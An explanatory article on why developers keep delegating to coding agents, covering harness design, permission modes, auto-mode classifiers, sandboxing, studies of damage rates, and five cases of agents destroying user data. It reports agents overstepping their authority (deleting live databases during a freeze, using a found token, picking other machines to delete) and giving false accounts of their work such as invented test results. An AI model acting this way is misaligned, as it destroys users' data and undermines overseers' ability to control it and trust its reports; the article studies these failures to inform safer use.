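# Why experienced developers keep delegating to coding agents that sometimes cause damage

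## What is a long-running coding agent, and what is well-calibrated trust in one?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model edits files, runs commands and uses other tools to carry out a software task. A developer types an instruction such as "fix the failing tests", and the program works on it for minutes or hours before returning a result. Claude Code (made by Anthropic), Codex (made by OpenAI) and Cursor are among the best known. An agent works across the whole project and runs the code it writes, whereas older coding assistants could only read the open file and suggest lines for it.

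Agents also sometimes delete files, databases or infrastructure that their users wanted to keep. Many experienced developers know this and keep delegating, often with fewer checks than they started with. They may be careless or may be judging the risk correctly. To tell which, we need to know what the developer let the agent do unchecked and how dependable the agent is at that kind of work.

### How an agent works

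A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions. Anthropic describes the cycle for Claude Code roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the user's instruction to the model.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to read a file, change one, run a command and so on.
3. The harness runs the tool and passes the result back to the model.
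4. The model makes another tool call, or writes a final answer if the task looks complete.

Going by the example in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent asked to "fix the failing tests" might make calls to run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Each result shapes the next call, and one task can chain dozens of calls. The developer can't inspect the sequence beforehand because nobody writes it in advance.

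The agent runs commands with the developer's privileges. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." If the terminal is logged in to a company's cloud account, the agent is in effect logged in too.

A person can step in at several points:

- Before the work starts, the user can ask for a plan. The model reads the code and proposes changes, and edits normally wait until the user approves.
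- Before a single action, the harness can show a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse that action.
- During the work, pressing Esc cancels the running tool call. The user can also type a correction, which the model receives once the current calls finish.
- Afterwards, the user can read the changes and undo them. Claude Code copies each file before editing it and can restore the old version. The copies cover files only, so they can't bring back a deleted database or reverse a deployment.

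Pressing Esc helps less than one might hope, because many destructive commands finish before anyone has read them.

A long-running agent works for many steps, from minutes to hours, between human interventions. A model can take in only so much text at once, so Claude Code replaces the older parts of a long session with a summary, which can leave out early instructions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, even a boundary such as "don't push" (don't send changes to the shared copy of the code) can be lost this way. A user who needs a firm guarantee has to write a deny rule, which the harness applies whatever the conversation contains.

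### Ways of supervising one

Claude Code has six permission modes, and the status bar shows which one is on.

| Mode | What goes ahead without a permission prompt | What the user sees |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Manual | Reading files | A prompt before most edits, commands and network requests |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands inside the project folder | Finished edits; prompts for other commands |
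| Plan | Reading, plus exploratory commands that pass a classifier | A written plan to approve or send back |
| Auto | Most actions, subject to a classifier | A notification when the classifier blocks something |
| Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance | No prompts; the harness refuses everything else |
| Bypass | Nearly everything | A warning the first time, then a line in the status bar |

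"Accept edits" covers more than the name suggests. The common file commands include `rm`, which deletes files.

In Manual mode, the prompt for a test run shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command and four possible answers. Anthropic lists these as yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. The second answer in effect creates an allow rule, which is a standing permission for one pattern of command. Two of the three yes answers therefore reduce later prompts, and developers tend to hand over more approvals as they gain experience.

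In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Most reads and edits inside the project folder run without this check. For nearly everything else, the classifier looks at the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether to allow each action before it runs. By default it blocks production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage, commands that tear down infrastructure, and actions that irreversibly destroy files older than the session. After a block, the agent receives a reason and can try another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the user gets ordinary permission prompts again. Auto mode has been the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan, since version 2.1.283.

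Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The 17% is a rough guide at best, because it reflects about nine misses in a small sample and Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement on bypass mode but arguably a step down from careful manual approval, and does not recommend it as a replacement for human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

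Bypass mode skips the permission checks. On first use, Claude Code shows a dialog in which the user accepts responsibility for whatever follows, and later sessions don't show it. Deny rules still apply, and Claude Code still asks in the terminal before running a command it recognises as deleting the home folder or the root of the disk. If the user doesn't answer within two minutes, it refuses the command. Users can turn off this prompt by setting a variable called CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS. Anthropic advises using bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as containers and virtual machines, where the agent can't damage the host system.

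A sandbox limits what an action can reach once it runs, whereas permission modes determine who, if anyone, checks the action. In the set-up that Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes, the user names the files and network domains that shell commands may touch, and the operating system enforces the limit. By default, these commands can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and they need approval the first time they use a new network domain. The user can let sandboxed commands run without prompts or keep the prompts.

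The sandbox needs both its network and file limits. Anthropic points out that a hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys if its network access were not limited, and could escape the sandbox and reach the network if its file access were not limited. Even with both limits, sandboxed commands can still delete the project folder. The sandbox also constrains only shell commands, so Anthropic does not consider it sufficient by itself for fully unattended runs.

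Other agents offer similar controls. The code editor Zed, for example, lets users choose which tools run automatically and which need approval (*Tool Permissions*). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agents in production use as of April 2026. Fifteen had approval prompts, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, and 14 let users write policies. The paper also claims that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe. This seems to conflict with auto mode, where the classifier's approval is enough for many actions to run.

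Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended towards two extremes. Users got either frequent prompts, which gave them a lot of control but took a lot of work, or an automatic reviewer that they couldn't inspect or adjust very much.

### Approval and review, trust and reliance

Action approval means deciding whether an agent may carry out an action, while code review means reading the code it wrote. A developer can do either without the other. For example, accept-edits mode is for developers who would rather read a diff (a line-by-line comparison of old and new code) afterwards than approve each edit as it comes.

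For source code that is often a sensible trade, since a bad edit usually does little harm until someone runs it or merges it into the main codebase. It fails for a command that deletes a database, because the data is gone before there is anything to review. A developer who runs an agent in bypass mode with access to production passwords lets it run such commands without approval, even if they carefully read every line of code it writes.

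Trust and reliance are similarly distinct. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on people working with autopilots, industrial controllers and other automatic systems. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help with a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, what the person leaves to the system. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure, confidence in one's own skill and the effort of using the system.

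A developer may think poorly of an agent and still switch on bypass mode because of a deadline. Another may trust the same agent but answer permission prompts all day because their employer has disabled auto mode. A developer who never touched the setting may be in auto mode because Claude Code starts in it, so the setting is weak evidence of how much they trust the agent. A survey that asks developers how much they trust agents measures attitude, while a log of their settings measures behaviour, so neither can replace the other.

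Lee and See also say that trust can be based on a system's performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works, and whether that suits the job) or its purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. For a coding agent's individual actions, a developer has little besides performance to rely on, because knowing what the designers intended or how the agent's loop works doesn't let anyone predict the next command.

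### Calibration

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley call these errors "misuse" and "disuse" in a 1997 paper that supplied much of the field's vocabulary. Lee and See give examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automatic navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

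False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley. Permission prompts for harmless commands closely resemble false alarms, but developers may stop using the prompts rather than the agent, or leave the prompts on and gradually pay less attention to them.

Calibration, in Lee and See's definition, is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Over-trust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Two further properties make calibration more demanding than having the right general opinion of a tool:

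- Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If an agent becomes far less dependable and the developer's trust barely moves, resolution is poor.
- Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a developer trusts the agent to different degrees for different jobs. With high temporal specificity, trust shifts as circumstances change, for instance when the agent moves from a familiar project to a strange one.

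An invented example shows how much specificity can matter. Suppose 99.9% of an agent's source edits are safe, and 98% of its infrastructure commands (those that create, change or delete servers and databases). In a month it makes 1,000 source edits and runs 50 infrastructure commands, and the developer auto-approves all of them.

On average, each group produces one harmful action a month, so 1,048 of the 1,050 actions, or 99.8%, are fine. A developer who believes the agent gets it right about 99.8% of the time is well calibrated about the agent as a whole, but underestimates the failure rate of its infrastructure commands by a factor of ten.

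Now add costs. Say a bad edit takes 10 minutes to put right and a bad infrastructure command takes 16 hours, and that checking an action takes 30 seconds and always catches the problem. (Real checks are worse than that.)

| | Source edits | Infrastructure commands |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Actions per month | 1,000 | 50 |
| Chance that one action is harmful | 0.1% | 2% |
| Expected repair time with no checks | 10 minutes | 16 hours |
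| Time spent checking every action | 8 hours 20 minutes | 25 minutes |

Checking every edit would be disuse, because it would take more than eight hours of approvals to save ten minutes of repairs. Letting every infrastructure command through is misuse, because 25 minutes of checking would save 16 hours on average. Given these times, checking infrastructure commands saves time overall unless at least about 99.95% of them are safe. For source edits, the threshold is 95%, which the agent easily exceeds. Giving the agent equal freedom in both is therefore a mistake, even though its overall record is very good. Rules could fix this by letting source edits through and requiring approval for commands that touch infrastructure.

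The developer in the example sees only how the commands turn out, though, not the 98% success rate. If failures are independent, the chance that all 50 infrastructure commands succeed in a given month is 0.98^50, so the developer will see no failures from the riskier work in about 36% of months.

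## What damage do coding agents do, and how often?

That example used made-up failure rates because real ones are hard to find. The evidence about the kinds of damage agents do is much better.

### Damage in public reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, as groundwork for a filesystem that can undo an agent's changes. ("YOLO", short for "you only live once", is slang for letting an agent act without asking.) The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agents, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). Most (205) are GitHub issues, bug reports that people file with a software project. The rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws (11).

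The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as incidents, with confirmed harm; 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack the user through the agent; and the other 83 as weaknesses, which are flaws with no demonstrated impact.

The percentages below cover the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row leaves out reports where the answer was unknown, and one row adds up to 101% because of rounding.

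| | Share of reports |
| :--- | :--- |
| What the agent did | Overwrote or changed files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Harm outside the project | 42% (system files 15%, the user's own files 14%, secrets 13%) |
| What the agent did next | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, admitted the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When the user noticed | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
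| Recovery | Easy 31%, possible with substantial effort 29%, impossible 40% |

Data loss accounts for 40% of the 207 reports, with total loss in 23% and partial loss, such as work not yet committed to version control, in 17%. About a quarter of the reports are exploits, though, so these shares don't describe confirmed harm alone. Security researchers look for leaked secrets in particular.

Damage outside the project is harder to undo because version control keeps past versions of only the project's files. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, since the shell reads a bare `~` as the home directory. Another corrupted a settings file while installing a tool and then deleted the file, so the user lost all their server configurations and access tokens.

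The agents' own messages were an unreliable warning of damage. In most cases the agent kept working, and some of the false accounts included invented test results or recovery steps. The 83% of users who noticed immediately are not very reassuring either, because users who never notice a missing file can't report it. Security researchers reported the cases where the user stayed unaware, which typically involved stolen credentials.

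Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports and often found more than one. Harness failures contributed to 218 and model failures to 168. In 130 reports the model took a wrong action, for example deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 56 it failed to follow an instruction, and in 28 of those the harness had dropped the instruction when it condensed a long session.

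The user's part in approving actions contributed to 105 reports. In 80 of them the user had let the agent's actions go ahead automatically. According to Zhong and colleagues, these users accept the risk because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports the prompt told the user too little. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. (Some reports involve both problems.)

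Counting auto-approval as a cause means the user had no chance to refuse the action. The user might have approved it if asked.

### The missing denominator

The 80 reports involving auto-approve make up 28% of the 290 total, but we can't tell whether auto-approve is more dangerous than supervision without knowing what share of all agent work runs on it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. If 25% were also the share of auto-approved work across all agents and the whole period, auto-approved work would produce reports at about the same rate as supervised work. If the share were 5%, it would produce them at about seven times the rate.

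The same problem prevents any estimate of the overall risk. To turn 158 incidents into a rate, we'd need the number of sessions in those two years and the fraction of incidents that people report publicly. If there were 100 million sessions and one incident in a hundred reached the collection, there were 15,800 incidents, or about one per 6,300 sessions. With a billion sessions and one incident in ten, the rate is about one per 630,000. Neither pair of guesses is obviously wrong, and the resulting rates differ by a factor of 100.

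The counts for each agent don't show which one is safest. The collection has more reports about Claude Code than about Codex, but Claude Code may have had more users, or users who file more bug reports.

### Anthropic's flagged sessions

Companies that run agents can see sessions that outsiders can't. In August 2026, Anthropic used data from some of these sessions to argue for making auto mode the default. Its safety pipeline had flagged sessions from May and June for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model then graded each one on two scales from 0 to 10.

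The first scale measured harm. A 0 meant a fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file; a 7 meant harm to a production system, such as deleting rows from a live database; and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could separate harm that users requested from harm that agents caused with less direction.

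Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action at severity level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found that the rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so an ordinary user can't infer from them how often to expect serious harm. Anthropic doesn't give the fraction of sessions its pipeline flags. If it flags one session in 100, 6.3% of flagged sessions is about one in 1,600 manual sessions. If it flags one in 1,000, the figure is about one in 16,000. Both calculations assume that the pipeline misses no harmful sessions.

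The comparison between the modes is also less reliable than it looks. The manual figure is about 2.6 times the auto figure, so if the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm per session. There's no particular reason to think it did, but the published numbers don't rule it out.

Users also chose their own modes. A developer about to touch a production database may well switch to manual approval because the work is risky, which would put more production-level harm in manual sessions even if the approval prompts worked well. But auto mode allows longer unattended work, which gives an agent more chances to do damage in each session. Anthropic didn't adjust for either of these opposing effects.

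The result is also limited because people who share their data may do different work from those who don't, and because Anthropic reports no check of the model's grades against human judgement. The comparison leaves out bypass mode, where a serious-harm figure would be most useful.

The result suggests that manual approval, as people practise it, fails to stop a fair amount of serious harm. It's weak evidence about how much safer auto mode is.

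### Counts from session logs

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the best public count that also includes the number of sessions examined. It covers 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories, using logs that developers had published or agreed to share. A language model picked out episodes in which the developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done, and a second pass removed claims that the log didn't support, leaving 16,118 episodes.

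In 90.5% of episodes, the developer spent extra effort or lost trust in the agent, but the system wasn't damaged. In another 1,361 episodes the damage was easy to reverse, and in 11 it was hard to reverse. Most of those 11 happened because the agent went beyond what the developer had authorised. In one, the agent finalised a release without confirmation, and in another it rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work.

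Dividing by the number of sessions gives:

- Easily reversed damage: 6.6 episodes per 100 sessions, or about one for every 15 sessions. Three quarters of all damage was to the code or the task at hand, such as a broken build.
- Damage that was hard to reverse: one episode for every 1,870 sessions. With only 11 cases, sampling error alone allows anything from about one in 1,050 to one in 3,750 (a 95% interval, assuming that the cases are independent).

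Fewer than 1% of the damaging episodes were hard to reverse. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, recovery was impossible or took substantial effort in 69% of the reports where the outcome was known. The two studies define damage differently, but I think most of the gap comes from how the cases came to light. People who lose a hard drive tend to report it publicly, while people who spend five minutes fixing a build rarely do.

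One in 1,870 could easily be too low. Tang and colleagues counted only damage that a developer objected to in the log, so they missed anything a developer fixed without comment or never noticed. One of the two logging tools saves its records inside the project folder, so an agent that deleted the project could also have deleted the log.

The severity labels are also unreliable. In a sample of 100 episodes, the model's label matched the one that two experts settled on only 64% of the time, and the experts initially agreed with each other on 71%. Labeling errors could greatly change a count as small as 11. If one in 1,000 of the "effort or trust" episodes actually involved damage that was hard to reverse, there would be about 15 more cases and the rate would more than double. The 11 could also include less severe episodes that the model mislabeled.

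The rate also comes from sessions in which people were paying attention. In 91% of cases with a recorded outcome, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer pushed back. Tang and colleagues doubt that developers will review longer, more independent runs as continuously. Of the damage done by agents in the terminal, 7.8% already reached external systems, compared with 1.6% for agents in code editors.

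Problems also cluster within repositories. After a session with at least one episode of any kind, the next session in the same repository had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any. An average over 1,639 repositories may therefore differ greatly from the rate in a particular repository.

### Tests and company monitoring

Researchers can measure how often an agent does damage in tests because they know how many times they ran it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 harmless tasks, each with some tempting way to do more than the user asked. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of the production passwords. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest.

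Over about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI went out of scope 5.4% to 27.7% of the time, depending on the agent and the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, went out of scope 0.2% to 4.5% of the time. Even with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness.

These rates are far higher than any in the session logs, largely because Qu and colleagues kept only scenarios that could distinguish cautious from reckless behaviour. In most real tasks, the only copy of a password file isn't stored beside files that need deleting. "Out of scope" also includes reading sensitive files, which may do no harm. The results are more useful for comparing agents than for predicting a developer's losses.

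In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had a model continue real coding sessions towards three kinds of temptation. The agents overstepped in 1% to 94% of runs, depending more on the scenario than on the model.

Rates also change with each new model, and sometimes they get worse. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic safety document, lists failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview on a test of destructive actions. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took severe unrequested actions more often than GPT-5.5 in simulations based on the company's internal coding sessions. These are actions a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

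In one real case at OpenAI, a user authorised an agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others and ran the clean-up on those, possibly destroying uncommitted work. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low and cautions against treating its internal results as a direct measure of safety for outside users.

Anthropic's monitoring has similar limits. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored internal completions, but doesn't use that figure to measure destruction. A completion is a single reply from the model, so in sessions of 100 completions, 0.01% could mean as many as one session in 100. Anthropic also keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour, including deleting shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, but hasn't published how many sessions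 the log covers.

### What a user can work out

Serious damage is probably rare in any one supervised session. Even if Tang and colleagues missed nine out of ten cases, damage that is hard to reverse would occur about once in 190 sessions. But at the rate they measured, a developer who runs 1,000 sessions a year (about four per working day) has roughly a 40% chance of at least one such case that year. Sampling error alone gives a range of 23% to 62%, and differences in the agent, the task and the amount of supervision add further uncertainty.

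The developer's own record can't narrow down the damage rate much. As a rule of thumb, n clean sessions in a row rule out only rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A year of 1,000 clean sessions is good evidence against a rate above 0.3%, or about one in 330, but it does very little to distinguish one in 2,000 from one in 200,000. Ruling out the rate from the logs would take about 5,600 clean sessions, or more than five years at this pace, and the developer would have changed models many times by then.

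It is much easier to find out how much damage an agent could do than how often agents fail. A developer can check which passwords the agent's terminal can access, whether it can reach a production database, and which files exist in only one copy.

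## What do developers say and do after an agent has damaged their work?

Checks like these would have helped at least three of the people in this section. Jason Lemkin didn't know his agent was working on the live database. Alexey Grigorev didn't know deleting a database on Amazon's cloud would also delete its backups, and Jer Crane didn't know that a token stored in his company's files could delete production data. All three found out when the data disappeared, and afterward said they would keep using agents.

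Reports of damage usually end with the loss, and few cover what the developer did afterward. The five accounts below are among the best documented, but they vary widely in how much they cover. Lemkin has spent months writing about his later use of agents, while one of the other developers deleted his only post.

### Jason Lemkin and Replit, July 2025

Lemkin invests in software companies and runs SaaStr, a community for founders, but he isn't a professional developer. He was "vibe coding" (describing an app in ordinary language and leaving the agent to write it) on Replit, a website where an agent builds, runs and hosts the app. His case is therefore weaker evidence about engineers than the other cases are, but his record of what he delegated afterwards is by far the longest.

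Lemkin left nearly all the work on an app for finding and matching business executives to Replit's agent, including the code, database and deployment. SaaStr later recounted that after nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a "code and action freeze", when the agent was supposed to change nothing. Lemkin had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that recovery was impossible, but Replit's rollback function restored the data.

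SaaStr faults Replit for letting the agent work directly on live data, offering no way to enforce a freeze, and not giving the agent Replit's own documentation on rollbacks. SaaStr also asks whether it was itself at fault for never suspecting that the test and live versions shared one database. In SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production*, Lemkin is harder on himself, listing "blind trust in the AI", the lack of manual backups and an overly ambitious first project as his mistakes. Outsiders can't check how fair this division of blame is. The Stack pointed out that he hadn't published his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, and doubted that a quickly built pet project deserved the word "production".

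The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reported that Lemkin vowed never to trust Replit's agent again. SFist (2025) reported that he was still using it as of 26 July, after what he called "mega improvements". Replit had announced within 72 hours that it would separate test databases from live ones, add a planning-only mode, and make restoring easier.

His use of the agent then grew quickly. He put three apps into production within a month and had more than ten by late 2025, which together had been used over 750,000 times. In a post for SaaStr (2025), he wrote that the agent was now "part of my team". A later SaaStr summary puts the total at more than 12 apps.

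He was more selective about what he let the agent handle, though. He kept SaaStr's ten years of articles on WordPress because he wouldn't trust an agent with them. For a calculator that estimates a start-up's value, he worked out and tested the mathematics elsewhere and gave Replit only the finished tables to display. When he described these changes, the app whose database the agent had deleted still hadn't launched.

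Lemkin also uses agents heavily, and smaller damage is routine for him. In SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, he advises rolling back the agent's work at least once a day during active development, and says that all five apps he then had in production needed daily maintenance. Agents regularly reported that broken features worked. A rounding error in the calculator skewed the valuations of smaller deals by 37%, and he didn't notice for three weeks. He presents all this as a normal part of building software this way.

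Lemkin's posts show that a person can rely on agents without trusting them. In one post, he wrote that agents "cannot be trusted", no matter what they tell you, and also described three agent-built apps serving thousands of people. The vow that the newsletter reported may even have been sincere.

His explanation of the loss also changed later. In the late-2025 post, based on a talk he gave at Replit, he says only that his first attempt "didn't go well" because the app was too complex and the agent "too immature". If an earlier version of the agent was to blame, the deletion is weak evidence about the current one. That reasoning is partly fair, since Replit had changed how the agent accessed live data. It is less convincing for the agent's false claims that features worked, which he was still reporting after those changes.

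### Alexey Grigorev and Terraform, March 2026

Grigorev has the strongest engineering background of the five. He started as a Java developer, has worked in machine learning for over a decade, and founded DataTalks.Club, whose free courses have attracted more than 100,000 people. One of the tools he teaches is Terraform, a program that creates, changes and deletes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file listing the real servers and databases it manages, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list.

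He had asked Claude Code to set up a second website alongside the course platform, and he was running it in bypass mode. His interview in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* gives the sequence:

1. Claude Code advised him to keep the new site in a separate Terraform project. He refused, because sharing the existing network would save money.
2. The agent began creating about a hundred resources, when he expected five or six. The real state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform on the new laptop behaved as if nothing existed yet. Grigorev noticed and stopped it.
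3. He told the agent to delete only the newly created resources, to leave production alone, and to show him a list first.
4. Meanwhile he copied the real state file across in an archive. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, and he didn't notice.
5. The agent suggested running `terraform destroy` instead of deleting the remaining resources one at a time. Grigorev thought that made sense.

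The state file now listed the production system, so the command deleted that system. In a post on X, reproduced in *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, Grigorev said he had lost 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboards, along with the automatic snapshots. Amazon still had a hidden copy. He moved to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and got the database back after 24 hours.

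In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), the developer blames himself, saying that he "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks by letting it both make and carry out the changes. He told Rootly that Claude wasn't to blame. But he also said he wouldn't have made the same mistake by hand, because he knows exactly what happens when you unpack a production state file and then run `destroy`.

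A permission prompt might not have prevented the damage to Alexey Grigorev's work. When a reader of his newsletter asked whether it would still have happened if he had used hooks (checks that run before a sensitive command), he answered, "Most likely." He had seen the agent running `terraform destroy` and "was fine with it" because he didn't know the state file had changed. A prompt at the second step would have been more useful because it would have given him time to wonder about the hundred resources.

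Some readers were harsher. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026) called it "insane" to look at a Terraform plan after the changes have begun.

Afterwards, Grigorev kept using agents and took back some of the work. Quali's *Agentic AI*, a blog post by a company that sells infrastructure software, lists five changes:

- backups that Terraform can't delete
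- a daily test that restores one of them
- deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon's settings
- a state file stored online instead of on one laptop
- no Terraform commands for agents, which may draft a plan that he reads and carries out himself

The last of these is the clearest case of narrower delegation in any of the accounts, but it's unclear how long it lasted. The undated Rootly interview covers his new safeguards without mentioning it. He says there that an agent shouldn't have any access to a production database, but that he accepts the risk himself because fully separate accounts would be too much overhead for one person. He doesn't want to go back to working without agents, which he says save "so much time". He also suspects he is still overconfident about Terraform.

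### Jer Crane and PocketOS, April 2026

Crane founded PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and customer records for car-rental firms. In his post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, he describes a set-up that he considered careful. He used Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, which he called the best model on sale, and had written safety rules into the project. He doesn't describe his own programming experience.

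The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. When login details didn't match, it searched for another way in and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses, but Crane did not know that it allowed any operation at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume that held the production database, apparently assuming that the volume was confined to staging.

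The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups stored in the same volume. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people were arriving to collect cars. Two days after the deletion, he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway keeps separate disaster backups, and its chief executive said that restoring them took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

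Crane blamed Cursor for advertising protections that failed, and Railway for giving every token full permissions, asking for no confirmation and storing backups alongside the data. He left the question of the model's responsibility for a later piece and took almost no blame himself. He wrote that the company would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. Railway's chief executive described the cause as a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions, but acknowledged that the agent had called an old part of Railway's system that lacked delayed deletion, which Railway has since added.

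Four days after the deletion, Crane told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would use it every day. "I think you'd be stupid not to," he said. He added that he had thought his company was protected, and that people don't fully understand the risks. It is unclear from the interview whether PocketOS's agents would keep the same access.

By then he had his data back, which must have made optimism easier, but that can't be the whole explanation. When he published his original post, the last three months of data seemed to be gone, and all his demands were for safer products. In the post, he warned other customers about Railway but said nothing about PocketOS giving up agents.

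### The 48,218 files, September 2026

The next developer is known mostly as Craig, because the agent's message to him began "Craig — stop and read this." He had a large collection of software for analysing historical stock option prices. He has deleted his Reddit post about what happened, so the details come from press reports.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* explains that Craig had given Claude Code eleven repair jobs. The agent was to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went smoothly. The eleventh involved replacing an old test environment that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point elsewhere on the disk. These pointed to Craig's working files. When the agent cleared out the old environment, it followed the junctions and deleted the files there.

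The agent deleted about 55,550 files in 103 seconds. About 7,300 were meant to be deleted, but the other 48,218 were live. It also deleted the project's version history, so Git, the version-control program, could still list thousands of filenames but couldn't restore their contents. Other Reddit users suggested file-recovery software, but it isn't clear whether it worked.

Craig's reaction was "This can't be real," according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The Reddit post drew more than 1,400 replies, which put nearly all the blame on him. Most faulted him for keeping no copy of his work on a remote service such as GitHub. There's no public record of what he delegated next.

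His instructions had been sensible, and the agent seems to have been trying to follow them. It deleted the originals because it failed to recognise them. An instruction to protect certain files doesn't help much when the agent is wrong about where they are.

### Nikolay Tolochko and Google Antigravity, April 2026

Tolochko, who calls himself an analyst, was building a messaging app with Antigravity, Google's coding agent. He wrote on Google's forum for AI developers that he had asked for a limited change and the agent had deleted one of the app's core files. He titled the thread *Formal Complaint Regarding Deletion of a Critical Project File*.

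He soon added that this was the fourth time. Each time, the agent had opened files it hadn't been asked to open and then deleted files through shell commands. He had backups, so he mainly lost time rather than data. The agent had also garbled code by saving it in the wrong text encoding, then broken it completely while trying to repair it.

Tolochko blamed the model and Google, but other users blamed him. One asked whether he had set terminal commands to run automatically, and another said he must have approved the deletion, since Antigravity asks by default. He replied that he had never changed the settings and would never knowingly approve a destructive command, though he had given permission for the work in general. The dispute may stem from that general permission, because a user can agree to a job without realising that one of its commands deletes a file. No one in the thread produced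 a log that would settle it.

He asked for a full refund and said he was disputing the payment with his bank. The four deletions had "completely undermined" his trust in the service, and he considered it unsafe for his work. Of the five, he came closest to no longer using coding agents, but he was giving up only on this product. He wrote that no other agent he had used behaved like this.

He quit as a customer even though he had backups. He objected to having to spend time worrying about how to protect the project from a tool he was paying for.

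### Comparing what they did next

| Developer | Recovery | Whom they blamed | Delegation afterwards |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Lemkin | By rollback | Replit and himself | More apps with the same agent, but the most valuable content kept away from it |
| Grigorev | After 24 hours | Himself | Continued, with Terraform commands taken back for at least a time |
| Crane | After two days | Cursor and Railway | Daily use, with any new limits unstated |
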